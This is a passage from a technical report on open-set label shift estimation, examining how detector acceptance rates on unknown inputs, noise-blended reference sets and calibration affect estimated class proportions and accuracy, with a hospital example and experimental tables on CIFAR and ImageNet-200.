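To use this bound, a user has to know the calibration error. Garg and colleagues show that after recalibration on $n$ labelled inputs, this error is at most the smallest error that the chosen calibration method can achieve, plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. In the open-set problem, these inputs must include reference inputs, so a small reference set limits the accuracy of the calibration. If the user estimates $\rho_s$ instead of choosing it, the bound needs another term for the error in $\hat\rho_s$, because that error changes the vector $\tilde c$ by which the algorithm divides.

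The last link is from the proportions to the accuracy of the corrected classifier. A short argument supplies it when $\tilde f$ is calibrated and $\tilde c$ is known. Suppose the estimated ratios lead the classifier to choose class $a$ for an input when the true ratios favour class $b$. Measured against the source population, the loss in the chance of being right is $\tilde w_b \tilde f_b - \tilde w_a \tilde f_a$. Since $a$ won with the estimated ratios, $\hat w_a \tilde f_a \geq \hat w_b \tilde f_b$, and the loss is at most

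$$|\tilde w_b - \hat w_b|\, \tilde f_b + |\tilde w_a - \hat w_a|\, \tilde f_a.$$

Calibration makes the average of $\tilde f_j$ over the source population equal to $\tilde c_j$. Averaging the losses over all inputs then gives

$$\text{accuracy lost} \leq \sum_{j=1}^{K+1} \tilde c_j\,|\hat w_j - \tilde w_j| = \sum_{j=1}^{K+1} |\hat\pi_j^{+} - \tilde\pi_j|,$$

where $\hat\pi^{+}$ is the estimate of $\tilde\pi$. The comparison is with the best classifier that anyone could build from the same outputs. If the hospital estimates the shares of A, B and the new disease as 0.10, 0.68 and 0.22, when the truth is 0.08, 0.72 and 0.20, its corrected classifier is at most 8 percentage points less accurate than with the true shares. The actual loss is usually much smaller, because only patients close to the boundary between two diagnoses get a different one. If $\tilde f$ is not calibrated, the bound needs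 another term, which is the average calibration error multiplied by the largest ratio (2.88 in the hospital).

Methods that train new models have some guarantees of this kind. In the paper that named the open-set problem, Garg and colleagues prove finite-sample convergence for the class proportions, but they prove convergence to the best classifier only for linear models on Gaussian data. Liu and colleagues have guarantees for both the proportions and the classifier under a parametric model of how the input density differs between classes. Their method has to model the inputs, whereas Ye and colleagues use only the outputs of two existing models.

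Even with all these terms, the bound would hold only if the reference set has the same distribution as the target's unknown inputs. The calibration error, $\rho_s$ and $\mu_0$ all depend on that set. If the hospital's reference cases are easier to recognise than the new disease, its estimates will converge to the wrong shares, and enlarging the three samples will not reveal the error.

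## Where the detector's acceptance rate on unknown inputs comes from

The linear correction, the joint equations and open-set EM all depend on how the detector treats unknown inputs, and this is the hardest thing for a user to measure. The hospital can measure $\mu_1$ by running the detector on held-out source patients. But $\mu_0$ is the acceptance rate for a disease of which the hospital has no confirmed cases. Those patients are somewhere in the target data, mixed in with everyone else, and the overall acceptance rate of 74% fits many combinations:

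| If the detector accepts this share of unknown inputs | the known share is |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.20 |

Choosing among these combinations takes an extra assumption. Liu and colleagues note that existing methods often assume the new class is separable from the old ones. Using a reference set instead assumes that the detector accepts the stand-ins as often as it accepts the real unknown inputs. Theorem 4.4 requires both to have the same distribution, but the linear correction uses only the average acceptance rate.

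### Reference images made from noise

Ye and colleagues make their reference set out of the source data. They blend each source image $x$ with random noise:

$$x_{\text{ref}} = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. They set $\gamma$ to 0.2 for CIFAR10 and ImageNet-200, and to 0.1 for CIFAR100. If the pixel values also have a standard deviation of 1, which is a common way to prepare images, noise makes up about 1% of the variance of the blended image at $\gamma = 0.1$, 6% at 0.2 and 50% at 0.5.

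Blending source images with noise takes little effort and doesn't require guessing which new classes will turn up. But the blended images still belong to known classes and differ from the source only in appearance, whereas the unknown inputs in the target belong to new classes. For example, a photo of a cat with 1% noise is still a photo of a cat. The acceptance rate on blended images therefore measures the detector's response to noise, and it might be higher or lower than the rate for a new class.

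For ImageNet-200, Ye and colleagues set the threshold midway between the median scores of the source images and the blended images. If the blended images have the lower median, the detector accepts at most about half of them, regardless of how many real unknown images it would accept. Ye and colleagues also rescale the estimate of $\mu_0$ with a parameter $T$, which they set to 2 on all three datasets, so the final value depends on this choice as well as on the measurement.

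The joint equations also require an estimate from the reference set of how often the classifier gives each label to the unknown inputs that the detector accepts. The classifier probably gives lightly blended images the same labels as their originals. In the hospital example, it would then label half of them A and half B, whereas it labels 70% of the real new patients A. The resulting error is small as long as the detector accepts only 10% of the new patients, with $\pi_A$ estimated at 0.11 instead of 0.10.

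#### The test of different noise levels

Ye and colleagues varied the noise level $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.5 on CIFAR100, using OpenMax as the detector. The table shows the average squared error in the ratios $\pi_j/c_j$ for one of their label shifts, in which the most common class has ten times as many images as the rarest. "Near" unknown images come from datasets of similar photos, and "far" ones come from datasets of digits, textures and scenes.

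| $\gamma$ | Near, 50% unknown | Far, 50% unknown | Near, 9% unknown | Far, 9% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 2.15 | 0.043 | 0.082 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 3.10 | 0.039 | 0.094 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 3.07 | 0.034 | 0.089 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 3.09 | 0.035 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 3.14 | 0.041 | 0.102 |
| No correction | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that performance is stable as $\gamma$ varies. That is fair from 0.2 upwards, but the error for far images at a 50% unknown share rises by 44% between 0.1 and 0.2. The stability means a user doesn't have to tune $\gamma$ finely for this detector and dataset.

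Results from five reference sets made the same way don't show that the blended images are good stand-ins for unknown inputs, because all five sets can share the same error. When half the inputs are unknown and far from the training data, the estimate is five to seven times worse than no correction at every noise level.

The test also provides little evidence about the known share, where $\mu_0$ matters most. The error measure covers only the proportions of the known classes, which is why the bottom row is the same at both unknown shares. The linear correction does not change $\pi$, so an error in $\mu_0$ at that step would not appear in the table. The noise level affects these numbers only through the logistic curve and $\rho_s$, both of which Ye and colleagues fit with the blended images.

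### The bias from a wrong acceptance rate

Suppose the detector really accepts a fraction $m_0$ of the unknown inputs, while the user believes the rate is $\mu_0$. The average output over the target is then $\rho' = \rho_t\mu_1 + (1-\rho_t)m_0$. Putting this into the linear correction gives

$$\frac{\rho' - \mu_0}{\mu_1-\mu_0} = \rho_t + (1-\rho_t)\,\frac{m_0-\mu_0}{\mu_1-\mu_0}.$$

The second term is the bias. If the hospital's detector accepts 40% of patients with the new disease, it accepts $0.72 + 0.08 = 80\%$ of all patients. If the hospital instead assumes the 10% estimated from the reference set, it estimates the known share as $(0.80-0.10)/0.80 = 0.875$ instead of 0.80, and so believes that 12.5% of its patients have the new disease when 20% do.

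With more data, the hospital becomes more certain of the wrong number. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the 95% margin is about ±0.04, which is already too narrow to include the true value. With 10,000, it is about ±0.01.

The same equation in terms of the unknown share is easier to interpret:

$$\text{estimated unknown share} = (1-\rho_t)\,\frac{\mu_1-m_0}{\mu_1-\mu_0}.$$

The estimate is the true unknown share times a constant, which is $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ here. The error therefore grows in proportion to the unknown share:

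| True unknown share | Inputs accepted | Estimated unknown share | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 87.5% | 3.1% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 80% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 65% | 31.3% | 18.8 |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 30 |

A wrong $\mu_0$ cannot make a hospital report a new disease that isn't there, whereas unequal acceptance rates among the known classes cause the largest error when nothing is unknown. A wrong $\mu_0$ also preserves relative changes. If the new disease grows from 5% to 20% of patients, the estimate also quadruples, provided the detector keeps accepting the same fraction of those patients. A hospital that only wants to know whether the disease is spreading can therefore use a poor reference set.

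For a detector with a low $\mu_0$, an error in that rate can lower the estimate much more than it can raise it. If the hospital's detector accepted none of the new patients, the estimate would be 22.5% instead of 20%. If it accepted 90% of them, the same rate as for known patients, the estimate would be zero.

Ye and colleagues observe that their estimates of the known share vary linearly with the true value. The formula gives a straight line for any $m_0$, so linearity is not evidence that the reference set gives the right $m_0$. A slope of 1 would be evidence, because when $\mu_1$ is correct, the slope is 1 only if $m_0 = \mu_0$.

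The error also affects predictions for individual patients and the estimated proportions of the known classes. The hospital would calculate from its estimates that 1.6% of accepted patients have the new disease, when 10% do (80 out of 800). If the classifier labels 70% of those 80 patients as A, the joint equations give $\pi_A = 0.17$ instead of 0.10.

### Near and far unknown inputs

How wrong $\mu_0$ might be depends on how much a detector's acceptance rate varies between kinds of unknown input. Detector benchmarks divide unknown inputs into *near* and *far*. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for image detectors, near datasets differ from the known classes only in what the images show, while far datasets also look obviously different. For the hospital, a near unknown might be a new infection with symptoms like those of A, and a far one might be a blood sample contaminated in the laboratory.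 The noise-blended images fit neither group, because their appearance changes but their class does not.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the benchmark, and Ye and colleagues built their experiments on its code and datasets. For a classifier trained on CIFAR10, the near datasets are CIFAR100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also contain photos of objects. The far datasets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so it is hard to say which new classes are similar to them. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the ImageNet datasets by how well detectors performed on them. This grouping creates part of the gap between near and far on ImageNet, but the gap still shows how much the choice of dataset can matter.

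The paper's main results are AUROC values, which don't give acceptance rates directly. The last two columns of the next table show a rough conversion calculated for this report, not measured rates. The conversion assumes that the scores of known and unknown images follow bell curves of equal width and that the threshold accepts 95% of known images.

| Detector on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Implied $\mu_0$, near | Implied $\mu_0$, far |
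|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 74% | 57% |
| Largest logit | 76.5% | 89.6% | 73% | 45% |
| OpenMax | 74.8% | 89.3% | 76% | 46% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 90.2% | 80% | 43% |
| ASH (prunes the network's activations) | 78.2% | 95.7% | 71% | 22% |

ASH has the best AUROC of the five in both groups, but that does not protect a user from a bad reference set. Its implied acceptance rate also differs the most between the groups, which can make the error larger. Suppose a user measures $\mu_0 = 0.22$ on far images, but the real unknown images are near and the detector accepts 71% of them. The estimated share of unknown images is then only $(0.95-0.71)/(0.95-0.22)$, or about a third, of the true share. If 20% of the images are unknown, the user will report 7%. The reverse mistake, a near reference set with far unknown images, gives an estimate of about 60%.

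The differences are smaller on CIFAR10, where the same five detectors score only 2 to 4 points higher on far datasets than on near ones. On CIFAR100, far datasets are actually harder for the detector that uses the largest class probability. Its AUROC is 80.3% on near datasets and 77.8% on far ones. A user therefore cannot assume that a reference set that looks easy gives a lower limit for $\mu_0$.

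Direct measurements of acceptance rates are in Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They tested 14 image classifiers with ImageNet as the known data. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, detectors based on logits accepted over 60% of unknown ones on average. (They call this rate FPR@95. Zhang and colleagues use the same name but treat unknown inputs as the positives, so their figure is the share of known images that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. It cannot stand in for $\mu_0$.)

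Li and colleagues also tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on its own dataset. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, the detectors accepted over 95% of the inputs from one other dataset and over 92% from a second. For the first, $\mu_0$ is at least as large as $\mu_1$, and the linear correction divides by a number close to zero. For the second, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ is at most 0.03, so an error of one percentage point in $\mu_0$ would shift the estimate by at least a third of the unknown share.

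### Whether better detectors could solve the problem

A detector that rejected nearly all unknown inputs of every kind would have a $\mu_0$ close to 0 and would not need a representative reference set. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studies when an algorithm can learn such a detector, using the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A problem is learnable in this theory if some algorithm, given enough training data, comes close to the best possible result with high probability. Fang derives a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet and uses it to prove that detection is not learnable in several settings. Some assumptions behind these impossibility results may fail in practice, and Fang also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical scenarios.

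Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish *uniform* learnability, where one sample size must suffice for every case, from *non-uniform* learnability, where the required size can vary by case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases.

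Neither result gives the hospital a value for $\mu_0$. Both are about training a good detector, while the hospital needs the acceptance rate of the detector it already has.

Li and colleagues object, more practically, that most detectors measure the wrong thing. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that distinguish the two, and it may confidently label an aeroplane that has those features. Detectors based on logits measure how unsure the classifier is about the label, but an input can be ambiguous without being new. Many ImageNet photos, for example, show objects from several classes, and the AUROC for telling these photos from unknown ones was only about 0.6. Detectors based on features measure distance from the training data, but the classifier may never have learned the features that set a new class apart. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and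 trucks and then showed it dogs, a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

They also estimated how much of the error is unavoidable. For each network, they trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, whereas an ordinary detector is trained without the unknown ones. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two on the harder datasets. For the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was still below 95%. Real detectors did worse, partly because the best features to use are not known in advance. Choosing the best features for one unknown dataset improved a distance-based detector by over 10 points on average, but in their example the same choice made detection worse on other datasets.

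The obvious fix is to train a classifier with an extra class for unknown inputs, but as with the reference set, the examples of that class have to resemble the inputs that will arrive. Li and colleagues trained such a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the unknown examples. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, since these resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic to have suitable examples in areas such as autonomous driving, where the unexpected inputs are different every time.

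A detector that measures the wrong thing can still give the right estimate of the known share if $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are correct and far enough apart. Benchmark results such as ASH's 95.7% show that detectors often work well, and Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally improves them. The objection still matters for the estimate because $\mu_0$ depends on which features the new class shares with the old ones, so it is not a fixed property of the detector and can vary even within one dataset. In a collection of texture photos, for example, the logit-based detectors could not distinguish the striped textures from ImageNet photos at all.

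### Reporting a range or checking some patients

A user who can't justify a single value of $\mu_0$ can report the results for several. Suppose again that the detector accepts 40% of patients with the new disease, and so 80% of all patients. The hospital tries three reference sets:

| Reference set | $\mu_0$ | Estimated known share |
|---|---|---|
| Source patients with noise added to their results | 5% | 0.88 |
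| Patients from another department | 20% | 0.86 |
| Patients with a rare disease that resembles A | 45% | 0.78 |

The hospital would report a known share of 0.78 to 0.88, which includes the true value of 0.80. The estimate falls as $\mu_0$ rises, so the lowest and highest rates determine the range. Averaging the three rates would give a single estimate of 0.85, but the weights would be arbitrary.

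Apart from sampling error, the range is guaranteed to contain the true value if the real unknown inputs are a mixture of the kinds in the reference sets. Their acceptance rate is then a weighted average of the three sets' rates, and the hospital doesn't have to know the weights. If the detector accepted 60% of the new patients, more than in any reference set, the range would be 0.87 to 0.93 and would miss the true value. It therefore helps to look for a reference set that the detector wrongly accepts as often as possible, whereas adding a fourth set that it easily rejects achieves little.

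A hospital that worries about this can choose an interval for $\mu_0$ that is wider than its measurements. If $\mu_0$ is between 0.05 and 0.60, the known share is between 0.67 and 0.88. With 1,000 source and 1,000 target patients, extending each end by its normal-approximation margin of error gives 0.57 to 0.92, so between 8% and 43% of patients have the new disease. This range is too wide to be very useful. The lower end is less precise because the gap $\mu_1-\mu_0$ shrinks as $\mu_0$ rises, which magnifies every other error. A prior distribution on $\mu_0$ would express the same uncertainty more smoothly, but unlabelled target data can do little to narrow it.

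If doctors examine and label 100 randomly chosen target patients, the fraction found to have a known disease estimates $\rho_t$ directly, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08. This method needs no reference set and no assumption about the detector.

The detector can make the estimate more precise for the same number of labels. The hospital samples accepted and rejected patients separately, finds the unknown share in each group, and averages the two shares, weighted by group size. Labeling 70 accepted and 30 rejected patients reduces the margin of error to about ±0.07. If the detector accepted only 10% of the new patients, labeling 50 from each group would give a margin of about ±0.05. A wrong belief about $\mu_0$ does not bias this estimate, because the unknown share in both groups comes from the labels.

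If a hospital labels only the patients whom the detector rejected, its confirmed cases make a bad reference set, because the detector's acceptance rate on them is 0 by construction. The same applies to cases that doctors investigated because of an alarm. Labeling only rejected patients is a good way to find cases, though, since 60% of them have the new disease, compared with 10% of accepted patients.

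A random sample also checks the reference set. Among 100 patients, about 20 will have the new disease, and the detector will have accepted about 8 of them. If the true acceptance rate were 10%, the chance of seeing 8 or more would be less than 1 in 1,000. However, using the new rate of 40% in the linear correction gives a margin of about ±0.10, which is wider than the ±0.08 from counting the labels. The measured rate is more useful next season, when the hospital can apply it to new patients without labelling anyone, as long as the unknown disease is the same.

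Labelling can be difficult because doctors may not recognise a disease that nobody has described, or may need months of follow-up to rule out the known ones. A random sample can also miss rare unknown inputs. If 1% of patients have the new disease, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. But the bias from a wrong $\mu_0$ is proportional to the unknown share, so it is usually small at 1%. At 20% or 50%, the bias is large enough to matter, and 100 labels are enough to reveal it.

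## What the experiments show

Ye and colleagues tested their method on labelled photographs, so they could compare every estimate with the truth. The tests cover three datasets, five detectors and 24 combinations of label shift and share of unknown images. When the target contains unknown images, the method usually estimates the class proportions much better than closed-set methods do. On CIFAR100, however, it can be several times worse than making no correction, and better estimates rarely make the classifier much more accurate.

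### Classifiers, detectors and shifts

Ye and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which contain small photos in 10 and 100 classes, and on ImageNet-200, which contains larger photos in 200 classes. They trained three classifiers per dataset, each with a different random seed, using the OpenOOD benchmark's training recipe. They took their unknown images from the benchmark's near and far datasets. Each published figure is an average over the three classifiers and over either all the near datasets or all the far ones.

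All five detectors work on the trained classifier:

- OpenMax models each class's features with a Weibull distribution and moves probability from the known classes to "unknown" when an image fits its class badly.
- MLS uses the largest logit as its score.
- ReAct caps unusually large activations in the network's last hidden layer before computing a score.
- KNN measures how far an image's features are from those of its 50th nearest neighbour in the training data.
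- ASH sets most of the activations in an intermediate layer to zero before computing a score.

The classes are equally common in the CIFAR training data and nearly so in ImageNet-200. To create a *long-tailed* shift, Ye and colleagues removed test images so that class sizes fall steadily from the first class to the last ("forward") or from the last to the first ("backward"). The most common class has 10, 50 or 100 times as many images as the rarest. For a *Dirichlet* shift, they drew the class proportions at random. All possible proportions are equally likely when the parameter α is 1, and the proportions stay fairly close to equal when α is 10.

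They then added $r$ unknown images for every known one, with $r$ set to 1, 0.1 or 0.01, so unknown images made up 50%, 9% or 1% of the total.

### How to read the error figures

The error measure is the average squared error in the ratios that the correction uses:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} (\hat w_j - w_j)^2, \qquad w_j = \pi_j/c_j.$$

An error of 0.01 means that the estimated ratios are typically off by 0.1. The measure leaves out the known share.

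The values in the "Baseline" row of the error tables match those obtained with no correction, where every ratio $\hat w_j$ is 1. For the mildest long-tailed shift on CIFAR100, if the class sizes fall from 90 images to 9, setting every ratio to 1 gives an error of 0.426, the same as in the table.

The same check resolves a discrepancy in the test set sizes. Ye and colleagues list 9,000 validation and 1,000 test images for CIFAR100, while *COOkeD* (2025), a detection paper that uses the same OpenOOD splits, lists 1,000 validation and 9,000 test images. With 1,000 test images, or 10 per class, the baseline error would be 0.524, so Ye and colleagues probably swapped the two columns. About 3,500 known images remain after the mildest long-tailed shift and about 1,900 after the steepest, so at an unknown share of 1%, the CIFAR100 tests contain only about 20 to 35 unknown images.

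### Errors in the class proportions

The table shows four settings, chosen to include both successes and failures. "EM" is the closed-set algorithm, and the last five rows show the open-set method, with one detector per row.

| | CIFAR100, ratio 100 forward, near, 9% unknown | ImageNet-200, ratio 10 forward, far, 50% unknown | CIFAR100, ratio 10 forward, far, 50% unknown | CIFAR10, ratio 100 backward, near, 1% unknown |
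|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.405 | 0.436 | 0.426 | 1.540 |
| BBSE | 0.173 | 1.148 | 4.118 | 0.002 |
| EM | 0.132 | 4.095 | 9.656 | 0.003 |
| MAPLS | 0.164 | 3.004 | 7.481 | 0.032 |
| OpenMax | 0.081 | 2.500 | 2.223 | 0.001 |
| MLS | 0.126 | 0.118 | 1.289 | 0.002 |
| ReAct | 0.110 | 0.103 | 1.138 | 0.003 |
| KNN | 0.235 | 0.158 | 1.188 | 0.001 |
| ASH | 0.217 | 0.110 | 1.015 | 0.901 |

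In the first column, every method has far lower error than no correction, and OpenMax has the lowest. MLS and ReAct also do better than closed-set EM, but KNN and ASH do worse. Adding a detector therefore does not always improve on closed-set EM, even in a setting that suits the method.

The benefit is largest in the second column, where half the images are unknown. All three closed-set methods in the table increase the error there. Four of the five detectors reduce it to between 0.10 and 0.16, about a quarter to a third of the error without correction.

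Ye and colleagues also tested RLLS, a regularised version of BBSE. Its error is within 0.01 of the uncorrected error in every setting, so doing better than RLLS in these tests amounts to doing better than making no correction. This suggests that the regularisation was so strong that RLLS barely corrected the classifier.

#### How closed-set methods fail

Closed-set EM has an error of 9.656 in the third column, about 23 times the error without correction. An error this large requires EM to assign the unknown images to very few classes, and assigning the unknown half of the target to two or three of the 100 classes would produce about this error. This is plausible for far images, since a classifier trained on everyday objects may well give most handwritten digits the same few labels. Near images are more varied and spread over more classes, and EM's error with them is only 0.870.

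BBSE's bias is proportional to the unknown share, so its squared error should grow roughly with the square of that share. EM's error follows the same pattern. When the unknown share falls from 50% to 9%, its square falls by a factor of 30, and EM's error on far images falls by a factor of 29, from 9.656 to 0.328.

#### Gains that do not come from removing unknown images

OpenMax also does much better than closed-set methods in some settings with very few unknown images. On ImageNet-200, with a backward ratio of 100 and 1% near unknown images, its error is 0.031, compared with 0.346 for closed-set EM and 0.298 for MAPLS. The gap is too large for the unknown images to explain.

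On ImageNet-200, Ye and colleagues threshold their detectors, so the open-set method estimates the class proportions from the accepted images alone. The improvement must therefore come mainly from leaving out the *known* images that OpenMax rejects. This may help because the classifier is confidently wrong on those images, and such errors are especially harmful to EM. EM also depends on the classifier being calibrated, and the description of the closed-set runs doesn't mention calibration. A calibrated closed-set method might have narrowed the gap.

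These results are still useful in practice because users care about the final error. They also mean that on ImageNet-200, users could get the same estimates of $\pi$ by dropping the rejected images and running existing label shift code.

### Where the method does worse than no correction

In the third column of the table, the open-set method cuts the error of closed-set EM by at least three quarters with every detector. Yet all five detectors still do worse than no correction. OpenMax's error is about five times the uncorrected one. (In the test of noise levels, the same setting gave 2.15 instead of 2.22.)

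On CIFAR100 with an unknown share of 50%, the method does better than leaving the classifier uncorrected in 32 of the 40 combinations of detector and label shift for near images, but in only 12 of the 40 for far images.

The cause is probably the unknown images that the detector accepts. The accuracy results for OpenMax imply that it flags about 68% of the far images in this setting, while MLS flags about 88%. The accepted images are still assigned to a few classes, as they are with closed-set EM. Their effect on the error is roughly quadratic, so accepting 32% of the far images rather than 12% matters a lot, although MLS loses part of this advantage by rejecting more known images.

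On ImageNet-200, far images lead to smaller errors than near ones. With MLS and an unknown share of 50%, the error in the table's setting is 0.118 for far images and 0.194 for near ones. The detector seems to reject enough far images that the rest have little effect. OpenMax is again the exception, with an error of 2.500 for far images.

The reference set may add to the problem on CIFAR100, where the logistic curve depends on the noise-blended images. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) reports that MLS, with a larger network trained on CIFAR100, has an AUROC of 73.5% for pure noise, 77.7% for CIFAR10 photos and 83.3% for house numbers. These AUROC differences show why a curve fitted to one kind of image may not suit another, although pure noise is not the same as a lightly blended photo.

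The method also does poorly under mild shifts. With α at 10, the uncorrected error on CIFAR100 is only about 0.1, because the true proportions are already close to equal. This matches the theoretical value, $(K-1)/(K\alpha+1) = 99/1001$. When half the images are unknown, even if they are near ones, the method's error is between 0.29 and 0.70 for the five detectors, well above the uncorrected error. When 9% are unknown, four of the five detectors again do better than no correction, with errors between 0.042 and 0.077.

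#### ASH on CIFAR10

The last column of the table shows a different failure. When only 1% of images are unknown, closed-set EM has an error of just 0.003 on CIFAR10, but the open-set method with ASH has an error of 0.901.

With ASH, the error in this setting is 0.969 at an unknown share of 50%, 0.891 at 9% and 0.901 at 1%. Since the error hardly changes as unknown images become rare, it must come from how ASH treats the known ones. If the detector rejects most images of some classes and few of others, the accepted images no longer have the right class proportions. EM could compensate if the combined model were calibrated, but it evidently is not.

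The standard deviation across the three classifiers is 1.173, larger than the average, which suggests that one classifier produced most of the error. A user with the same detector and dataset could therefore get a small or large error, depending on the classifier.

The user can check for this failure before deployment by running the full method on several samples of held-out source images, each with different class proportions and no unknown inputs. If the estimates are already poor, the detector is unsuitable for this classifier, whatever its AUROC.

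### Which detector to choose

No detector is best in every setting. OpenMax tends to have the lowest errors when few images are unknown and some of the highest when half are unknown. Most of the other detectors show the opposite pattern. The accuracy figures help explain this difference.

Ye and colleagues count accuracy over all $K+1$ classes, so a model appears to be right about an unknown image when it flags it. If a model labels a fraction $k$ of known images correctly and flags a fraction $u$ of unknown ones, its accuracy is $\rho_t k + (1-\rho_t)u$. Accuracies at two unknown shares are enough to solve for $k$ and $u$. For CIFAR100 with a forward ratio of 100 and near unknown images, before any correction for label shift:

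| Detector | Accuracy, 1% unknown | Accuracy, 50% unknown | Implied share of known images labelled correctly | Implied share of unknown images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 65.1% | 62.7% | 65% | 60% |
| MLS | 54.9% | 70.6% | 55% | 87% |
| ReAct | 54.9% | 70.6% | 55% | 87% |
| KNN | 57.4% | 70.7% | 57% | 84% |
| ASH | 54.0% | 67.9% | 54% | 82% |

When the unknown share is 9%, the accuracies calculated from the implied shares are also within 0.6 points of the published ones, so this reading of the figures is probably right.

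The share of known images labeled correctly is 10 percentage points lower with MLS than with OpenMax. All five rows use the same classifiers, so this must be mostly because MLS rejects more known images. But MLS also catches many more unknown images. On these figures, OpenMax gives the more accurate model when fewer than about 29% of images are unknown, and MLS does when more are.

A rough estimate of the share of unknown images therefore helps in choosing a detector. When that share is 1%, a user of MLS would do better to ignore the detector and label images with the classifier alone. The classifier alone should label at least about 65% of known images correctly, because it reaches that figure even when OpenMax rejects some of them.

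### Why accuracy barely changes

Ye and colleagues' results on classification accuracy are much weaker than their results on estimation. In the conference programme, they described their method as effective "in both estimation error and classification accuracy", but their abstract in the proceedings does not include this phrase.

The accuracy tables compare up to three versions of each model. "Original" is most likely OpenMax's own output, and it appears only for OpenMax, which has its own probability for "unknown". "Baseline" is most likely the classifier combined with the rescaled detector, without correction for label shift. The third version includes that correction.

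| Setting, with 1% near unknown images | Original | Baseline | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ratio 100, OpenMax | 90.19% | 89.80% | 89.93% |
| CIFAR100, ratio 100 forward, OpenMax | 65.20% | 65.10% | 66.76% |
| CIFAR100, ratio 100 forward, MLS | | 54.90% | 55.35% |
| CIFAR100, Dirichlet with α = 10, OpenMax | 66.96% | 64.22% | 64.19% |

On CIFAR10, the correction never changes accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and in many settings the printed accuracies with and without it are identical. Two of the CIFAR10 tables are captioned as showing backward shifts, but one of them must show forward shifts. It is probably the first, because ASH is much more erratic in the second, as it is in the error figures for backward shifts. The 0.2-point limit holds in both tables.

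The gains on CIFAR10 are small because the classifier is too confident for the estimated ratios to matter. If it favours one class by 1,000 to 1, a correction by a factor of 10 leaves odds of 100 to 1 and the same label. Only images near the boundary between two classes can change label, and a good CIFAR10 classifier has few of those. Poor estimates cannot explain the small gains, since with OpenMax the estimated ratios are nearly perfect when few images are unknown.

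CIFAR100 has more classes that are easy to confuse, so there are more errors that the correction could fix. The gain with OpenMax is 1.66 points, close to the largest in any of the tables, 1.70. The gains with the other detectors are below 0.8 points. One reason may be that these detectors reject more known images, and reweighting A against B does not change the result for an image that the model still labels as unknown.

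The choice of detector has a much larger effect than the correction for label shift. In the second and third rows of the table, switching from MLS to OpenMax improves the corrected result by more than 11 points, about seven times the gain from correcting OpenMax for label shift.

In the last row, the corrected model is 2.8 points less accurate than OpenMax's own output. Almost all of the loss occurs between "Original" and "Baseline", before the correction. Converting OpenMax's output into $h(x)$ seems to make the model reject more images. That raises accuracy when half of them are unknown, where the baseline scores 66.69% and the original 64.18%, but lowers it when only 1% are. The correction for label shift then has almost no shift to correct, because the classes are nearly equally common. It isn't clear why the conversion lowers accuracy so much less in the long-tailed tests.

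#### The effect of the known share on the labels

A correction that used the share of images that are known should have changed more labels than this one did. Suppose the detector's probabilities are based on half of all images being known, when 99% are. The correction would then multiply the odds that an image is known by 99. For an image with $h(x) = 0.05$, the odds would go from 19 to 1 against to about 5 to 1 in favour. MLS would then accept most of the known images it had rejected, and accuracy would rise by 10 points or more, but the observed rise is less than half a point.

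Possible explanations are that the detector's outputs for rejected images are too close to 0 for the correction to reverse, that the estimated known share is much lower than 0.99, or that the "Baseline" version already includes the estimated known share. The tables don't show which explanation is correct, so they provide little evidence that correcting for the known share improves a classifier's decisions.

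#### Bad estimates that do little harm

On CIFAR100, far unknown images make the estimated class proportions worse than no estimate at all, but they hardly reduce the accuracy of the labels. With a forward ratio of 10, half the images unknown and OpenMax as the detector, accuracy rises slightly, from 66.58% to 66.78%. If the accepted unknown images are concentrated in a few classes, the estimated shares of all the other classes shrink by about the same factor. The correction depends on relative proportions, and these stay roughly right among the other classes.

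The damage therefore depends on how the estimates are used. A hospital that only relabels its patients might not notice the problem, but one that publishes the number of cases of each disease could report a large outbreak of a disease that few patients have.

### Estimates of the known share

Ye and colleagues plot their estimates of the known share against the true share and report that the linear correction brings the estimates closer to the true values. The straight lines in these plots are based on only three true values, 0.50, 0.91 and 0.99, and the last two are close together, although similar plots appear for many shifts and detectors.

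The plots also don't cover targets where most inputs are unknown, which is where a wrong $\mu_0$ causes the largest errors. On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, the estimates get closer to the truth because of the heuristic adjustment of EM's result. This improvement is little evidence that the reference set gives the right $\mu_0$, because the adjustment could also be compensating for calibration errors.

### What remains untested

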